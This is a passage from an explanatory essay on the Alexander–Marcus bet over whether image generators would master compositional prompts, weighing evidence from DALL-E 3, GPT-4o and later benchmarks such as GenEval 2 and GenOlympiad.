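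For DALL-E 3, OpenAI changed the training data. Captions on the internet tend to name the main subject of a picture and leave out details such as the background, the colours of things and where they are. A photo labelled "my llama" doesn't help a model learn what "a bell on its tail" means. OpenAI therefore trained another model to write long, detailed captions, and used these for most of DALL-E 3's training. This teaches the image model what the words in a prompt refer to, without requiring a larger network. DALL-E 3's two passes can't be credited to better captions alone, however, because OpenAI said that the model also had other improvements, which it did not describe.

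GPT-4o changed the design again. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a single neural network handles text, images and audio. A separate image model no longer has to work from another model's encoding of the prompt. In a safety document released with the image generator, OpenAI (2025) described it as autoregressive, unlike DALL-E, and built into ChatGPT. OpenAI claimed the generator could handle 10 to 20 objects in a picture, where other systems struggled with five to eight, and attributed this to "tighter binding" of objects to their traits and relations. On the launch page, OpenAI illustrated the claim with a grid of 16 objects, including an orange cat in a black baseball cap. OpenAI picked this grid as the best of five attempts.

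Gabriel Goh, who led the work, speculated that drawing in sequence might account for the better binding. That can't be the whole explanation, because Parti and OpenAI's original DALL-E from 2021 also drew in sequence. Imagen 3 is a diffusion model, so if it really did pass three or four prompts, giving up diffusion wasn't necessary.

GPT-4o may still rely partly on diffusion. A sample picture on the launch page shows a whiteboard sketch of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, feeding into a diffusion stage that produces the pixels. The sketch may show how GPT-4o works, or only a design that OpenAI's staff found interesting enough to put in a prompt. OpenAI has not confirmed the design or disclosed the model's parameter count, the computing power used to train it, or the pictures and captions it learned from. The company mentions "aggressive post-training", meaning further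 training after the main run, but doesn't explain what that involved. Any of these could explain the increase from two passes to five.

### Why the bet cannot separate the causes

The table has no sizes for the models that scored well enough to win. Among the three models whose sizes are public, scores don't consistently rise with size, although three models marked by different people are too few to show much. The evidence that size helps comes from developers' experiments, in which they enlarged one part of a model and kept the rest the same. Nobody did that with the five prompts. Google had four sizes of Parti in 2022, and running the prompts on each would have been a better test of Alexander's theory than the bet was.

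The bet was not designed to test the theory, and each developer changed several things between models. Alexander had in mind a successor to DALL-E 2 that was bigger but otherwise unchanged, and OpenAI did not release one. DALL-E 3 was trained on new captions, and GPT-4o had a new design and new training. Both may also have been larger.

Scale and design are also hard to separate in principle. Replacing CLIP's single embedding with the output of a language model is a design change, but it works well because the language model is large. Detailed captions are a change in the data, but OpenAI needed a capable model to write them by the million. Generating images inside GPT-4o would help little if GPT-4o were bad at language. But people still had to work out where the prompt should enter the network and what the captions should describe, partly by studying errors like the red and blue cubes.

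The result is fairly good evidence for the broad scaling hypothesis, that models will keep improving without fundamentally new methods, because diffusion, autoregressive drawing and large language models all existed when Alexander and Vitor made the bet. The narrower claim in the title of Alexander's post, that size by itself solves the flubs, remains untested.

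## What the result shows about compositionality and sceptics' predictions

If DALL-E 3 had been equally good at all five prompts, it would almost certainly have won the bet for Alexander in January 2024. Its success rate in Chen's test was 22 per cent. At that rate, each prompt has about a 92 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.78¹⁰), and the model should win more than 99 times in 100. Even a model that draws each scene correctly one time in ten would win about 77 per cent of the time.

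DALL-E 3 lost because nine of its eleven correct images were of the cat in the top hat and the other two were of the farmer. A model equally good at every prompt would pass two or fewer about once in 200 tests, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the result. DALL-E 3 had apparently learned to draw some combinations and not others.

Ten attempts help only a model that sometimes gets a scene right, so the rule was very lenient about reliability but much less lenient about range. A model could have won with three correct images out of 50 if they were for three different prompts, while DALL-E 3 lost with eleven. Range is also closer to what compositionality means, because somebody who understands "on its tail" can apply it to a llama as well as to a cat.

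### Marcus's statistical objections and Winoground

Marcus thought the rule was too lenient, writing in 2022 that no schoolchild gets ten tries at every exam question. He also thought five prompts were far too few. A fair coin lands heads five times in a row once in every 32 attempts, so three successes out of five seemed to him to show very little. Alexander had also tried several models and announced the best score, which makes a fluke more likely.

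The coin is a poor comparison because it lands on heads half the time, while a model that can't combine objects is very unlikely to put a bell on a llama's tail by accident. One unmistakable picture is enough to show that a model can draw that scene. The objection is much stronger against conclusions about other scenes, since even GPT-4o's five first-attempt successes are compatible with a model that fails on nearly half of similar prompts.

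Marcus preferred Winoground, the test that Thrush had offered to help Google run. In it, a system has to match two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". According to Marcus, the test had 1,600 items, people got about 90 per cent right, and no model did much better than chance. Both captions name the same things, so a system can't use the shortcut that was available to CLIP in training.

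Winoground tests whether a model can match captions to pictures, not whether it can draw. Imagen produces pictures rather than choosing between captions, so a researcher would have to adapt it to take the test. Even then, a good score would not show that it could draw a fox in lipstick, just as many people can tell that a horse is badly drawn but can't draw a good one. A large set of new drawing prompts, with people judging the results, would have been a better test than either Winoground or Alexander's five prompts.

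### A larger drawing test

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. The benchmark's 800 prompts combine 40 objects with colours, materials, patterns, numbers and relations, mostly at random. One is for "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". The prompts have three to ten elements, and one with ten is for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Human raters checked each element in a sample of the images, and an image counted as correct only if every element was right.

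The best of eight models, Qwen-Image, got 35.8 per cent of the pictures fully right when a language model expanded the prompts first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 32.3 per cent. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, got 2.5 per cent. Kamath and colleagues did not test GPT-4o.

Qwen-Image got about 85 per cent of the individual elements right. If its mistakes were independent of each other, it would draw a ten-element scene correctly about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). But the four newest models were close to zero on the most complex prompts. Either the elements interfere with each other, or the long prompts contain more of the difficult elements, such as numbers, positions and actions like "chasing". Counted in roughly the same way, the bet's prompts have six to nine elements, but they are easier because none asks for more than one of anything.

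Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 96.7 per cent by human judgement on the original GenEval, whose prompts have at most two kinds of object. So by late 2025 the best models had more or less mastered simple combinations but still failed on most complicated ones. Alexander and Marcus had each reported something similar about GPT-4o that summer, but disagreed about what it meant.

### Marcus's reply to the victory post

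The day after Alexander's victory post, Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet. But he accused him of a "motte and bailey", which here meant defending the modest claim that GPT-4o could draw the five scenes and then acting as if he had proved the bolder claim that AI had mastered compositionality.

Alexander had indeed opened his 2025 post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", which is more than the terms required. He had been more careful in 2022, when he said he was not claiming that Imagen had fully mastered it. But Marcus did not mention that the 2025 post also included a prompt that GPT-4o failed. Alexander had asked for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under its arm and reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet. A raven on the fox's shoulder was to have a key in its mouth. Readers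 noticed that the shoulder the raven sat on was not properly attached to the fox.

Marcus wrote a harder prompt, which asked GPT-4o to line up five figures on a stage in a fixed order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

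By the standard of the bet, four failures prove little, because a model that gets a scene right one time in ten will fail four times in a row about 66 per cent of the time. But Marcus wanted a model that people could rely on, and four failures are fairly good evidence against that, because even a model that was right half the time would fail four times in a row only 6 per cent of the time.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

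Marcus also raised the problem of data contamination. If test items get into a model's training data, success on them may not show a general ability. The bet's prompts had been public for three years, and AI companies employ many contractors who could produce examples to fix a known failure. He argued that GPT-4o succeeded on prompts people had already discussed but did worse on new ones. However, his new prompts were also much harder, which would produce the same pattern even without contamination.

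Finding the prompts on the web would not have helped a model much, because most of the pictures posted with them were wrong. A company would have had to commission correct ones. Google evidently had not done this successfully for the best-known prompt, a horse riding an astronaut. *Image generation* reports that Marcus tried it in June 2025 on Imagen 4, then Google's newest model, three years after his essay named after the prompt. The model failed all four times.

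Marcus's regular co-author, Davis, reports similar evidence in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), which returned to 17 prompts the two had first used in 2022. Davis gave ChatGPT three tries at each prompt and explained what was wrong after each failure. It failed on 11 prompts in November 2024, but on only four of those 11 in July 2025. Contamination might account for some of this improvement, but GPT-4o had trouble with the bicycle with no wheels even though that was also an old prompt. It left the front wheel on at first, and it never got the chain right.

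Alexander answered in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeds on other prompts of about the same difficulty, and he linked to an example in the comments. One of his readers changed the colours and shapes in Marcus's old prompt about stacked blocks, and asked for a horse riding a cowboy instead of an astronaut. ChatGPT drew both. It failed on a newer Marcus prompt, about a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that shows 3.20. Image models tend to set watches to 10.10, the usual time in advertisements.

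A few examples chosen by readers can't rule out contamination, but they are the right kind of test because the prompts are new and no harder than the original ones. They make contamination an unlikely explanation for most of GPT-4o's success.

### Limited memory or missing understanding

Alexander said he had already answered all of Marcus's other objections in his discussion of the fox prompt. There he compared GPT-4o to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't keep all of it in mind. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, since the model has the prompt in front of it the whole time. He based the comparison on arithmetic, where AI often fails at about the same point as people do. For example, it can multiply two-digit numbers "in its head" but not three-digit ones.

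In 2022 Marcus drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of failure. Google's language model Minerva could multiply two-digit numbers but not four-digit ones, and he took this to mean that it had no abstract idea of multiplication.

Alexander had also put Marcus's GPT-3 questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right to GPT-3's 63 per cent. He argued that the child had every part of the brain that adults have, so failing such questions does not prove that an ability is absent. But similar scores can have different causes, as Marcus argued in his 2025 reply, citing the psychologist John R. Anderson. Marcus used this point against Alexander's five successes, though it applies equally to Marcus's own four examples of failure.

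A person who can't multiply four-digit numbers in their head can usually do it on paper, because they know the procedure. Letting the model work in steps is one way to test Alexander's explanation. He predicted that hard prompts would stop being a problem once AI could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back to Move Forward*, built a system in which a planning model prompts an image model for a picture, checks the picture against a list of requirements and has it corrected. If a correction makes the picture worse, the planning model can go back to an earlier version. The system scored 84.3 out of 100 on GenEval 2, while an earlier version of its image model scored 33.8 on its own. Nano Banana 2, a newer Google model that drew each picture in one go, scored 63.4.

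These scores are too high because software awarded them. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6, when human raters had found 31 per cent of the same model's pictures fully correct. Wang and colleagues also trained the planner on prompts written for this benchmark, and the system chooses its final picture using the same type of score. Even so, such a large gain suggests that the image model could draw many of the right parts and relations, but not all at once, which favours Alexander's explanation. Marcus could reply that a planner working through an explicit list is closer to the systems he recommends than to a bigger image model.

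### Image models in 2026

It is unclear how the newest image models do on the exact fox and stage prompts, but results on similar ones are mixed. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture from OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. Marcus's horse and Willison's pelican test were both famous by then, so the model may have trained on either, but probably not on the two combined.

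Expert ratings also rose. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated how well pictures matched their prompts, from 1 to 10. GPT Image 1, the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI sells to developers, averaged 5.48, and GPT Image 2 averaged 8.96.

But the same ChatGPT model that drew the pelican could not draw a spider without its left front leg. The programmer Will Keleher reports in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* that it removed a different leg, which was still the closest any model had come. This resembles the errors with Marcus's one-armed person and wheel-less bicycle. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) suggest in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that this may be because training data almost never include descriptions of what is absent from a picture. They also argue that the networks' basic design is unsuited to strict logic and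 that simply scaling them up will not fix this.

The hardest recent test is in *GenOlympiad* by Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), who wrote 801 prompts with the help of AI. One asks for a ship's compass whose needle points at the setting sun, and another for 23 dice that add up to 131. Google's Nano Banana Pro met every requirement on 23.9 per cent of the prompts that software could grade, compared with 14.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 and 5.2 per cent for GPT-Image-1.

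Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the low scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. Many of the prompts also test more than compositionality. When a language model rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, with much of the gain on prompts like the dice one, which require a calculation before drawing. Rewriting did not help with spatial and three-dimensional reasoning.

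The best score, 40.5, went to GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew by writing a computer program, though its pictures were less attractive. OpenAI has since released another image model, which *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) advertises mainly for its speed and more precise editing.

### The other predictions

Vitor's prediction is the only one that has clearly failed. Vitor thought drawing scenes like these would require human-like general intelligence, but GPT-4o drew them in 2025 without it. Vitor had written of "truly solving" the problem, which the later benchmarks show nobody had done, but had agreed to use the five prompts as the test.

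In June 2022 Marcus made a different prediction about GPT-4, offering to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to it. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), because he expected that too. He thought particular errors would disappear with each new model, while Marcus thought there would always be others to find, and both can be true. When GPT-4 came out, a LessWrong member reported that it correctly answered 15 problems Marcus had used against its predecessors, and Marcus was soon pointing out new failures.

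Alexander offered five forecasts instead. Three concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Marcus answered each one in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*

| Alexander's forecast | His probability | Marcus's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Broadly agreed |
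| Before 2030, a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague |
| The first AGI will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Too vague |
| It will also do without the symbolic systems that Marcus recommends | 66% | Accepted the bet, and put the chance of needing symbols at 80% |
| It will also need no other paradigm shift | 40% | Accepted the bet, and put the chance of needing a shift at 90% |

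The two men agreed more than their exchanges suggest. Alexander's estimate of 40 per cent implies that he, too, thought a further paradigm shift was more likely than not. They differed more about symbols, meaning explicit facts and rules that a program can store and manipulate.

It will be hard to say who wins that part. GPT-6 Astra's programs are symbolic, and they produced better answers than any image model in Hu and colleagues' test. But a language model wrote them, and Alexander's forecast excluded only symbolic systems that people deliberately add. Alexander also presented the forecasts as beliefs and named no stakes.

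In his July 2025 reply, Marcus predicted that people would still easily find failures "evident even to a teenager" at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in less than an hour, and he blamed limitations built into language models. With a year to go, his forecast looks likely to come true, because even a spider with the wrong number of legs would count as such a failure. But that would not show that the limitations are inherent, just as Alexander's win did not show that larger models had solved the earlier errors because of their size.

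### Whether the sceptics moved the goalposts

Alexander titled the last section of his victory post "In Memoriam: Your Last Set Of Goalposts". He claimed that whenever people had said AI could never do something without real understanding, AI later did it with better pattern-matching.

Vitor does not deserve the charge of moving the goalposts. Vitor agreed to a test, conceded after losing, and only then complained that the prompts were too easy. The timing also weakens the charge, because Alexander had expected these problems to disappear within months, and the models kept falling short for more than two years.

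Marcus never accepted the five prompts as a test. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he wrote that his goalposts had not moved since *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis. He was still using the horse and astronaut test in June 2025, so he had not abandoned it before a model passed it.

But his examples have become harder. In a later post, *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, he asked for an unusually tall tandem bicycle with a rack and panniers. He found many mistakes, such as a gear mechanism inside the back wheel, but granted that the average human could not have drawn it correctly either. He expected racers, mechanics and designers to notice the problems, which is a much higher standard than avoiding errors a teenager would see. Data contamination is a good reason to keep changing the prompts, but not to make them harder.

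Marcus once said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a model just like GPT-3 but bigger could follow whole novels and films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. The test is clear, but no company is likely to build such a model without also changing the design. Marcus ended his July 2025 reply by asking Alexander for another bet. Alexander did not take up the offer in *Open Thread 390*, and the two might have struggled to find a disagreement to bet on, since Alexander had just published a counterexample of his own.
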